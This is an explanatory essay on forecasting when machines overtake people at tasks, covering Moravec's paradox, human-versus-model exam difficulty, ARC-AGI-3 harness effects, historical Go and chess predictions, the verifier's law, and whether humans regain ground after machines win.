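When natural selection has worked on a skill for long enough, nearly everyone is good at it. Erdil thinks such skills seem easy because we judge difficulty partly by how far the best people are ahead of the rest of us. That gap is small for walking and enormous for mathematical research. He suggests that the further the best people are ahead of the median person with the same amount of training, the earlier we should expect machines to do the task.

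Erdil's clue is about when a task gets automated compared with other tasks, not how long machines take to cross the human range. It is therefore compatible with the history of chess, where the wide human range kept machines behind the champion for decades. A wide range could mean that machines reach beginner level early and champion level much later.

Unlike the popular form of the paradox, Erdil's version makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In December 2024 he expected machines to automate the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novel writing and much of senior management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. His ranking also considers how much training data exists, so correct predictions would not be evidence for the evolutionary explanation alone.

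It has held up reasonably well so far. In mathematics, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Robots have also made progress, but in more controlled places. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A factory can arrange its production line to suit a robot, but people don't arrange their kitchens that way. In January 2026, Narayanan still listed robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers at home among the things people were waiting for.

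He warns against taking comfort from this. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics processors made object recognition much better. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind these networks in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Anyone who used the paradox to predict slow progress in vision would have been right for more than twenty years before the sudden improvement proved them wrong.

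### Comparing people and machines question by question

Exams avoid some of the sampling problem, because examiners choose questions without considering which are easy for machines. They also let us measure difficulty instead of guessing it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave four sets of exam questions to 21 large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer in writing. The examiners had already tried the questions on real students, with more than 300 medical students for each of the medical ones. To measure how hard each question was for the models, the researchers used the Rasch model:

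P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the language model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Apart from its units, this is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. The researchers then used rank correlation to compare the order of difficulty for students with the order for models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

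| Exam | Rank correlation | Questions that 90% of models solved | The same, among the third hardest for students | Share of the third easiest for students that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

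Models almost never failed the exam questions that students found easy. If the popular version of Moravec's paradox held for exam questions, such failures would be common and the correlations would be negative. Most of the medical questions that were hard for students were easy for the models, and the share was nearly as high as for medical questions overall. In mathematics, the questions that were hard for students were clearly harder for the models too.

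The medical correlation is low partly because the models were so good. If nearly every model gets the same three quarters of the questions right, a few stray mistakes determine how those questions rank in difficulty. Weaker models might have produced a ranking closer to the students'.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used far more models, including many weak ones, with over 4,000 for each of six benchmarks. They too found mostly weak correlations with human-based measures of difficulty, some positive and others negative. On one set of school mathematics problems, those that take more steps to solve were harder for the models (a correlation of 0.49). On a set of competition problems, the number of steps made almost no difference (−0.08). But these measures were things like the length of the answer or the school grade a question was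 meant for, not how many people got it right. A weak correlation may mean only that long answers are a poor sign of difficulty for anyone.

People's difficulty ratings do not always predict how well models will do. On the Arabic language test *AraLingBench* (2025), the models' median accuracy was 58% on questions that people had labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. *The Shared Word* (2026), a Dutch word-puzzle test, compared each model's answers with three human attempts at the same puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three attempts got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right, and its success rate on the other puzzles fell in between. Human difficulty was a useful guide for this model but much less useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three human attempts got wrong. The researchers found no single cause for these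 successes.

The order of difficulty for people and models matches most closely in studies of confusing sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranks seven types of sentence by how often readers misunderstand them, and the ranking for OpenAI's model o4-mini has a correlation of 0.929 with the one for people. Swapping two pairs of neighbours in a ranking of seven gives that figure. Averaging over many sentences of each type removes much of the noise that affects single questions, which probably helps to explain the high correlation. On a related set of sentences, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that larger models came closer than smaller ones to the human order of difficulty for individual items.

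A task's difficulty for people does not tell us its difficulty for machines when the two have trouble for different reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools results on language models that mark short school answers. The questions on which human markers disagreed were not reliably the ones the models marked badly. Human markers disagreed when the marking instructions were vague, while the models often made mistakes because of children's spelling.

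Most of the correlations in these studies range from about zero to strongly positive, and only a few are negative. They can't refute Moravec, because each study compares questions within a single kind of work, whereas he compared different kinds. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is harder than multiplying three-digit ones for both people and computers, and a cluttered photograph is probably harder than a plain one for both. But we can't infer from this whether the hardest multiplication is easier for a computer than the plainest photograph. A forecaster can therefore use human difficulty with some confidence to guess which questions in an exam a machine will get right last. It is much less help in predicting whether machines will master the exam before they can clean a room.

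### A test made of things people find easy

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, deliberately chooses tasks whose difficulty differs between people and machines. The benchmarks consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, and they are meant to measure what people can still learn to do more efficiently than AI. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, OpenAI's model o3 reportedly scored 92% on the first version's public puzzles, at a cost of about $2,900 per puzzle. The essay's author usually got the key idea in five to ten seconds.

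ARC Prize has since made two harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in 2026, is a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A player's score depends on how many actions they need compared with the median for people who completed the level. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests.

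ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the human score as 100%, meaning that people can solve every game. The average tester scored lower, at 48% by OpenAI's estimate from the records of their games. Both figures can be right if different people got stuck on different games or needed more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's older model GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

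On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. As the record grew, the oldest part disappeared too. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a technique called compaction, its score on the public games nearly tripled. ARC Prize then tested Astra on unpublished games both with its standard harness and with one that uses OpenAI's memory features:

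| Model and setting | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Astra, no reasoning effort | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the memory features and no reasoning effort than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort. Much of its apparent inability to learn new games was therefore due to an inability to remember them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because the harness treats every company's models alike and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should cope with it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored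 62.7%, which is still a very large rise from 7.8%.

ARC Prize, which designed the test, had misjudged it too. Before the launch, it expected that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than people, because the model would have to explore more. But with the memory features, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra may have found the games easy for different reasons than people do. People see a picture, while a model receives each screen as text, so the games hardly test the kind of vision that Moravec had in mind. Astra also kept notes, using coordinates for the objects and short codes for planned moves, while the human testers had no scratch paper. In a separate trial where it could write and run programs, Astra built a maze solver for one game and then added code to predict where the guards would go.

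## Can the difficulty be worked out from the task itself?

A forecaster can try to calculate how much work a task would take a computer, instead of asking how hard it is for people. Board games suit this approach because the rules fix how many moves are legal and how fast the possibilities multiply. Between 2006 and 2008, at least three people made such a calculation for Go, and their answers were more than a century apart.

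### Three calculations for Go

Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, made one in 2006 for an article that the Taipei Times carried. Chess programs looked ahead through the possible moves and replies and gave a score to each position they reached. Myers estimated that scoring a Go position took at least 100 times as long, and that Go offered four times as many moves at each turn. He concluded that a program playing Go in the same way would need about 10²⁷ times the computing power of a chess program. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the wait is

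log₂(10²⁷) × 1.5 years ≈ 90 × 1.5 years = 135 years

which is why Myers expected such a program in the 22nd century.

The answer depends heavily on how far ahead the program has to look, because the factor of four applies again at every move. Myers's two factors multiply to 10²⁷ only if the program looks about 41 or 42 moves ahead. Deep Blue looked that far in a few selected lines of play, but it usually examined every possibility only 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. For 12 moves, the factors multiply to 100 × 4¹², or about 1.7 billion, and the wait falls from 135 years to 46.

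Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, planned for a program that would look 12 moves ahead. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he argued that Deep Blue's method could produce a Go champion within ten years. Chess programs already had a shortcut that dropped a move once they knew another was better, which cut the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. A newer shortcut stopped analysing a line if a player would still be doing well after giving up a turn. Hsu thought that the two together would cut Go's 200 choices per turn to about their fourth root, or 3.8, fewer than the 6.2 a chess program faced with only the older shortcut.

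That left the problem of scoring the positions. A program can't count the stones on a Go board until it knows which ones the opponent can capture, and Hsu estimated that finding out could mean examining up to a million further positions each time. So he needed a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He reached that figure by multiplying three factors of 100: better chips, the use of 480 of them together, and ten more years of progress in hardware.

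Bob Hearn made the last of the calculations in an email after a professional played the program MoGo in 2008. MoGo used the Monte Carlo method, and one of its programmers had said that doubling its computing power let it win 63% of games against its old self. Hearn took this to be worth a head start of half a stone, so gaining a full stone would take four times the computing power, or about four years of progress in hardware. The professional thought that giving MoGo eight stones would make for a hard game, and at four years per stone, MoGo would need 32 years to gain those eight stones.

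| Forecaster | Method assumed | Extra computing power needed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers, 2006 | Search as in chess | 10²⁷ times a chess program's | 22nd century |
| Hsu, 2007 | Search as in chess, with more shortcuts | A million times Deep Blue's | By 2017 |
| Hearn, 2008 | Monte Carlo | About 65,000 times MoGo's | About 2040 |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so Hsu had the date almost exactly right, but he was wrong about the method. He had planned to search a million times more positions than Deep Blue, whereas AlphaGo searched thousands of times fewer (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out the moves worth considering and another to estimate who would win from a given position. It spent much more computing on each position than Deep Blue had.

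Calculations like these estimate how long one known method would take. If such an estimate is right, machines will win by that date, or sooner if somebody finds a better method. Hsu's reasoning could therefore support a prediction that a machine would win by 2017, but Myers's could not support a prediction that none would win before the 22nd century. Myers acknowledged this limit by estimating only when a computer could play Go "using these techniques". Even as a latest date, the estimate holds only if the method keeps improving. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* reported in 2014 that progress with the Monte Carlo method had slowed, following dramatic gains in the years after 2005.

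Some people did suggest what the better method might be. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002), a summary of a New York Times article with comments, includes the view that a strong Go program would have to learn from its own mistakes, which nobody yet knew how to program. ChessBase's editors thought brute force was far more likely to succeed first. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied to Hsu's article that Monte Carlo search was obviously the most promising direction, and AlphaGo did use a form of it together with its networks.

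Researchers had even tried having programs learn from human games. In 2006 a Microsoft team in Cambridge gave a program about 180,000 games between professionals. At 200 moves a game, that is 36 million moves, slightly more than the 30 million DeepMind first used to train AlphaGo. Yet the Taipei Times reported that Microsoft's program played a little worse than the best programs of its day, which were only as good as an average European club player. Ten years later DeepMind's network, after further training against itself, could beat the strongest existing programs without looking ahead at all, but the 2006 result gave little reason to expect the approach to succeed.

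### Counting the legal moves

Many explanations of why Go was hard for computers began with the number of legal moves. Arimaa's inventor relied on the same idea when he designed a game with thousands of possible moves per turn.

| Game | Average legal moves per turn | Machine first beats top humans in a match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35–40 | 1997 |
| Go | 200–250 | 2016 |
| Arimaa | 17,281 | 2015 |

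Arimaa has about 70 times as many possible moves per turn as Go, but machines beat humans at it slightly earlier. *A Look at the Arimaa Branching Factor* got the Arimaa count by using a program to list every possible move in 1,272,025 turns from real games.

The number of possible positions is no better as a guide. Go on a small board with nine lines each way allows about 10³⁸ positions, fewer than the roughly 10⁴⁵ in chess. Yet IEEE Spectrum reported in 2014 that programs were only level with the best professionals on the small board, although chess programs had been far ahead of people for years.

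These counts don't measure how hard it is to tell who is winning. A chess program can get a rough answer by adding up the values of the pieces. But in Go, a stone gets its value from its relationships with the stones around it, as David Stern, who worked on Microsoft's Go program, told the Taipei Times. A search that can't score the positions it reaches is not much use, even if there are few of them. And if a program can tell which moves are worth examining, as Sharp could in Arimaa, a huge number of legal moves does little harm.

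### What complexity theory leaves open

Computer scientists describe difficulty more rigorously using complexity theory, which studies how quickly the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To apply it to a board game, theorists imagine the game on an n-by-n board and ask how much harder it gets to work out the winner under perfect play as n increases.

*Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard* proves that this enlarged version of Arimaa is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most theorists believe that the hardest of these problems have no fast solution.

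The proof came years after Sharp had won the Arimaa prize, but it doesn't contradict that win. The theorem is about ever larger boards, and people play Arimaa on an eight-by-eight board. It also concerns the worst positions a theorist can construct, which may never come up in a game. Above all, it concerns perfect play, which people can't manage either. Charles Matthews, a strong amateur, guessed in the same Taipei Times article that a perfect Go player would be only a few stones better than a top professional. To beat the professional, a program had to play at a level somewhere between the two.

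Theorists had used a similar technique to prove the same result for chess, so the result can't explain why machines beat the best humans at the two games 18 years apart. According to an old version of Wikipedia's article on computer Go, some very hard mathematical problems can be expressed as Go positions, but this doesn't explain why humans were then better than programs, because people would find those positions hard too.

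In his essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan uses complexity theory to argue that some tasks will probably stay hard for AI forever. His examples are the NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check but which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. One is deciding whether a van can visit all of its customers within a given distance. As he says, researchers work on approximate versions instead, and an approximate answer is enough to beat people. If a program plans a route 1% longer than the shortest possible one and an experienced dispatcher's is 5% longer, the program has won. We can use complexity theory to identify tasks where perfection may be out of reach for everyone, but not to predict when a machine will do better than a person.

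### Claims that a task needs general intelligence

Other people have tried to judge how hard a task is by the abilities it seems to require. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He expected a program that good to have general intelligence, and imagined it turning down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

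Deep Blue could only play chess, and Hsu says in his IEEE Spectrum article that it probably scored a single position no better than a middling amateur would. It beat Kasparov because it could score so many positions.

Hofstadter's claim was about every possible way of playing chess, including ways nobody had thought of. But the evidence for it came from only one way, human thought, which happens to come with general intelligence. Myers's calculation has the same limit, since he could only consider a method he knew.

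Poker researchers made a more careful claim of this kind, with good reason. In 2002 a group at the University of Alberta built PsOpti, a program for limit Texas hold 'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. PsOpti assumed that its opponents played perfectly, and it did not learn their habits. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the player Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting this weakness. The researchers concluded that "opponent modeling will almost certainly be necessary" for a program to surpass all human players.

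Thirteen years later the same university produced Cepheus, which is for practical purposes unbeatable at the two-player game and plays one fixed strategy against everybody. It found the strategy by going through the game repeatedly, calculating how much better each alternative choice would have done, and shifting towards the better ones. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can work. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even against anyone in the long run, without knowing anything about them. Learning an opponent's habits helps a player win more money from people who play badly, but the researchers had earlier thought it was also necessary to avoid losing to people who play well.

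In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. One question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A person answers by thinking about what happens when we put one object inside another, and the designers hoped that a program would have to do the same. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of the questions right. They had learned from enormous amounts of text and then practised on many similar questions, but nobody had taught them how objects fit inside one another. Some researchers think that these models had picked up a little common sense. But the models still made errors about everyday matters that no adult would make, so a high score did not require the kind of understanding the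 designers had in mind.

Thore Graepel, who helped to coordinate Microsoft's work on Go, came closer to the truth than Hofstadter. He told the Taipei Times that Go required visual recognition, shape matching and logical reasoning, which people also use for hunting, chasing and defending territory. AlphaGo's networks did learn to recognise patterns of stones, but DeepMind needed pattern recognition only for Go, so the networks didn't have to learn anything about hunting.

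This sort of shortcut is possible because the task stays the same. Programmers can look for a trick that works only in limit hold 'em, and once they find it, it will keep working. A lawyer's or doctor's work changes, so a trick that works on this year's cases may fail on next year's. A claim that machines need general intelligence therefore deserves more weight when it is about a whole occupation than about an exam or contest.

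### Rules, simulators, data and answers that are easy to check

Forecasters have had more success identifying the conditions under which a machine can learn a task. In *What can machine learning do?* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell say a task suits machine learning if it has well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples and a clear measure of success. It should not require dexterity, mobility, a detailed explanation of each decision, or long chains of reasoning that rely on common sense or varied background knowledge. Some errors must be acceptable, and the pattern to be learned should not change quickly.

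They applied a longer version with 21 questions to various occupations. The results suggested, for example, that a machine could learn to sort the documents in a legal case but would have much more trouble interviewing witnesses or planning a winning strategy. This did not test the list, since nobody could yet know which ratings were right. They also said the list applied to the dominant method of the time, in which a program learned from examples labeled with the right answers.

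The condition about reasoning has become a poor guide to what machines can do. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, which would require long chains of reasoning and a good deal of background knowledge. The condition about dexterity is still a better guide, though robots now sort parts in some factories.

Older lists had the same problem, though each was a fair account of the methods of its day. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes a 2013 paper in which Frey and Osborne argued that computers do well when a programmer can write down what to do in every contingency. Neural networks soon learned tasks for which nobody could write such rules. Economists then began to describe AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but left out programs that write text and code.

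Erdil would rather start from the human brain, since it is proof that some kind of machine can do any mental task that people do. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a machine that learns as efficiently as we do. AI companies passed that figure around 2023. Erdil says they lack an equally good method of learning, and he thinks finding one could take anything up to 10⁴⁵ operations. That range is too wide to rule out much. And because the same limits apply to every mental task, we can't use them to predict which task machines will master first. To rank tasks, Erdil has to add other clues, such as where machines have more data than people.

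The part of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list that has lasted best is the exception they had to make for chess and Go, which require planning far ahead. A computer can simulate these games quickly and with perfect accuracy, so it can produce millions of examples and determine the winner of each game. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell saw the same advantage in some creative work. Software had designed a heat exchanger that met its requirements better than any human design, because the software could generate alternatives and test each one automatically.

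In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule, which he called the verifier's law. According to this law, the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. Wei counts a task as easy to check if it has an objective right answer and a computer can check many attempts quickly and reliably. It also helps if the check measures how good an attempt is, because the results then show whether a program is getting closer to a solution.

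Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade, and nearly all of them are easy to check. But a benchmark that is hard to check would probably never become popular. To tell how much ease of checking matters, we would need to compare these benchmarks with similar tasks that are hard to check.

Easy checking also doesn't guarantee that a program will ever have a success to learn from. A computer can check a twelve-letter password as quickly as a six-letter one, but there are about 300 million possible six-letter passwords and 300 million times as many twelve-letter ones. If the only feedback is "wrong", a program can't realistically find the longer password. Successes are much easier to get in games. When a Go program plays against itself, one side wins every time, even if both sides play terribly.

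The rule also can't be used to predict when machines will win. Go had fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner to each game in 1997, when Hut thought it would take a century for machines to win, and it had the same features in 2016, when a machine beat a top professional. Chess, Havannah and Arimaa have these features too, so we can't use them to predict which of the four games machines would win first.

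Data is more helpful for predicting when machines will beat humans, because it becomes available at a particular time. In 2010 researchers began a yearly competition, the ImageNet challenge, to label photographs using 1,000 categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that the best program got 28% wrong that year. In February 2015 a Microsoft program got 4.94% wrong, just below the 5.1% reported for people. The delay between the data becoming available and a program beating people was about five years. In Go it was at least ten, counting from Microsoft's collection of 180,000 games.

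Narayanan similarly sorts whole fields of work into closed domains, such as chess, and open ones, such as law or scientific research. He suspects that AI has trouble with legal reasoning because it can't write millions of arguments and find out at once which are good. In medicine, it may be held back by how little anyone knows. His evidence is programs that did well in narrow demonstrations but badly in real use, such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

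His own essay contains a counterexample. Driving on public roads is an open domain, because nobody can list everything that could happen. Yet "AI as Normal Technology" says that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, more than 15 years after Waymo began testing them on public roads. Machines may therefore eventually beat humans in an open domain, even if it takes a long time. People can also turn part of an open domain into a closed one. For example, a programmer who writes automatic tests for software gives an AI system something to check its work against, even though nobody has written rules for what makes software useful.

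### Predicting results one question at a time

These features all describe whole tasks, but some researchers try to predict whether a particular AI system will succeed at a particular question. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog. A passenger who knows only the average can't tell which system to trust on a clear day in the mountains, but someone who knows how winding and foggy the route is can make a good prediction for either system.

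*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) applied this approach to language models. Its method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it takes. A language model assigns the ratings by following written instructions. The researchers gave 15 models questions from 63 tasks and trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions each model would get right. This program did better than programs that worked from the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task it had not seen before.

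This is better evidence than any of the lists can offer, because the researchers checked their predictions against results. But its scope is narrower, because the program needs a model's results on many questions before it can predict how that model will do on others. It can show that a model tends to fail questions that demand a lot of specialist knowledge, but it can't predict when a later model will have enough of that knowledge. To predict the date, a forecaster would need to know how fast models are improving on each scale and assume that no new method will change the pattern. ADeLe's ratings also cover only written questions, so they can't be used to compare an exam with a job such as plumbing.

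### How much work people put in

We could not predict when a machine will succeed even with a perfect measure of difficulty, because that also depends on how many people work on the problem and with what resources. Suppose that building a program that masters a game takes 1,000 years of labour. If the work can be divided, ten programmers will need a century and five hundred will need two years.

The games in this history got very different amounts of work. ChessBase pointed out in 2002 that more than a hundred teams had written chess programs over the previous fifty years, while computer Go was relatively new. The article it was discussing mentions Dr Reiss, a computer scientist in London who worked on Go full time. He had an idea for a program that would learn by analysing professional games, but he didn't pursue it because it would have left him no time to update his existing program. When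 DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games more than a decade later, it had a whole team and, according to Silver and Hassabis, made extensive use of Google's computers.

Prize money alone was not enough to produce a program that could beat humans. The Taipei Times reports that a $1 million prize for the first program to beat a professional at Go was still unclaimed when its deadline passed in 2000. David Wu won the Arimaa prize, which was a hundredth of that size.

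The amount of work researchers will put into a problem is hard to predict, partly because it depends on how difficult people think the problem is. Researchers avoid problems that look hopeless and move to ones where a new method has started to work. Jonathan Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum in 2014 that ten years earlier he had not expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime. Monte Carlo search had since changed his mind, and his colleagues at the University of Alberta were among those working to improve the method.

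## Do humans ever win back a task that machines have taken?

It is hard to predict when a machine will pass people at a task, but there is a simpler claim about what happens afterwards, which is that people don't catch up again. To state it exactly, let M(t) be the strength of the best machine at time t, let H(t) be the strength of the best human, and let the gap between them be

G(t) = M(t) − H(t)

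The claim is that G changes sign only once, from negative to positive, as long as the task stays the same. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and its history, has made a similar claim about curves that show how performance grows with computing power or thinking time. He wrote that two such curves often cross, but "what they don't do is criss-cross repeatedly".

The claim is about strength, so it would be wrong only if humans became the stronger side again. A single human win does not refute it, because the two sides are about equal near the crossing point and luck decides many matches.

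If M never falls, and rises at least as fast as H after the crossing, then by arithmetic G can't become negative again. The claim depends on whether M and H really behave like this, and on whether one number can describe how strong a player is.

### Why machines should keep their lead

Human champions get worse with age, and their successors start as beginners, but a copy of last year's best program will play as well as it did before. The best machine available can only get worse if somebody withdraws the current one. IBM, for example, retired Deep Blue after it beat Kasparov in 1997, and the grandmasters who played matches against machines in the next few years faced programs on commercial computers, which examined far fewer positions per second.

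Copying a program also copies its faults, so a trick that beats one copy beats them all, which is not necessarily true of grandmasters.

Cheaper hardware helps too, since most game programs play better on a faster computer. In 1998 the chess program Rebel ran on an ordinary PC at a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. If computing power doubles every 18 months, PCs would need 15 years to close that gap. Yet by 2006 a program for ordinary computers had a higher rating than any human. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better programming.

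DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but other teams used its published methods to write strong Go programs that anyone could download. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of these, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo.

People also build on earlier discoveries, and the best human chess players have improved. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

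But people improve slowly. Between 2006 and 2020, the highest human chess rating on record rose by 31 points, while the top rating on the Swedish list of programs rose by 656. The human figure is probably too low, because Elo ratings are relative to a player's contemporaries, so the record need not rise if all grandmasters improve together. Even if the true human gain was ten times as large, programs gained more than twice that.

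Go players had a better chance of catching up, because they could learn from the programs that had beaten them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo's victories, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. But the programs were improving at the same time. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo in 2022 was much stronger than the best human players even when it searched only about 4,000 positions per move.

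### Chess after Deep Blue

The crossing in chess was untidy. Two yearly events in the 1990s let people play against programs in large numbers. The Aegon tournament in The Hague, where Rebel did so well, had a mixed field of human players that grew stronger over the years. The Harvard Cup in the United States pitted programs against grandmasters. This table gives the programs' share of the points, with a dash where there was no event or no usable total:

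| Year | Aegon tournament | Harvard Cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | – | 16% |
| 1990 | 44% | – |
| 1991 | – | 25% |
| 1992 | 42% | 28% |
| 1993 | – | 25% |
| 1994 | 50% | 39% |
| 1995 | 54% | 35% |
| 1996 | 54% | – |
| 1997 | 51% | – |

The programs' share rose over the whole period but fell several times, including at The Hague in the year of Deep Blue's victory. These dips don't show that humans recovered, because luck alone can easily move the share by two or three points in 300 games, and the organisers did not invite the same people every year.

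Results against the very best players also went back and forth. In Bahrain in October 2002, Kramnik won the second and third of his eight games against Deep Fritz by playing quietly for advantages that lay further ahead than the program could search, much as Levy had done in 1978. He then lost the fifth game through a blunder and the sixth after giving up a piece to start an attack, which was risky because programs are at their best when defending. The match ended 4–4. The next year Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz.

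The three matches add up to nine points each from 18 games. That score is consistent with equal strength, but 18 games are too few to rule out that either side was 50 rating points stronger. Someone who remembered Deep Blue's victory might have thought that humans were keeping up with machines or even recovering.

In June 2005 Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, got half a point from six games against Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of about 400 points. In late 2006 Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, lost 4–2 to a new version of Deep Fritz without winning a game. In one of his losses he overlooked that he could be checkmated on the next move. This was the last major match between a champion and a program on equal terms.

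About nine years passed between Deep Blue's win and the point where a champion had little hope in a match against a program. It took that long partly because programs overtook people at fast chess years before they did at slow chess.

### Does a person still improve a program?

After people could no longer beat chess programs, some tried playing with a program's help. Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players may consult a program during the game, and freestyle tournaments later let teams use any help they liked. If such a team beat a program playing alone, that would suggest people still have some knowledge of chess that the program lacks. It would not mean that humans had won the task back, because the team has a program too.

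Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked for evidence of this in eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. He used a stronger program, Stockfish 4, to analyse every game and measure how often the players chose the move it rated best, and how much worse their move was on average when they chose another.

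If the teams and the programs were equally good, we would expect each to have about half of the top performances. Measured by agreement with Stockfish, teams had 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But measured by the average size of their errors, teams did slightly worse than the programs.

The programs' best results on errors came from test matches in which they had two hours for the first 40 moves. The teams had less time, 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move, so their near tie on errors is somewhat better than it looks. But teams could also consult several programs and play the move that most of them recommended. This takes no knowledge of chess, and it would probably make a team's moves agree more often with those of a later program. Regan's figures make it likely that teams were at least as good as programs alone in those years, but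 they don't show how much of the teams' performance came from the players' judgement and how much from consulting several programs.

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use programs, and they have days for each move, so they have plenty of time to add whatever they can. The results of its world championship finals show how much harder it has become to win:

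| Final | Years | Winner's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1, for each of ten joint winners |

The figures for the 24th and 29th finals come from the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. Those for the 5th and 32nd come from Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to beat opponents who had the same programs he did.

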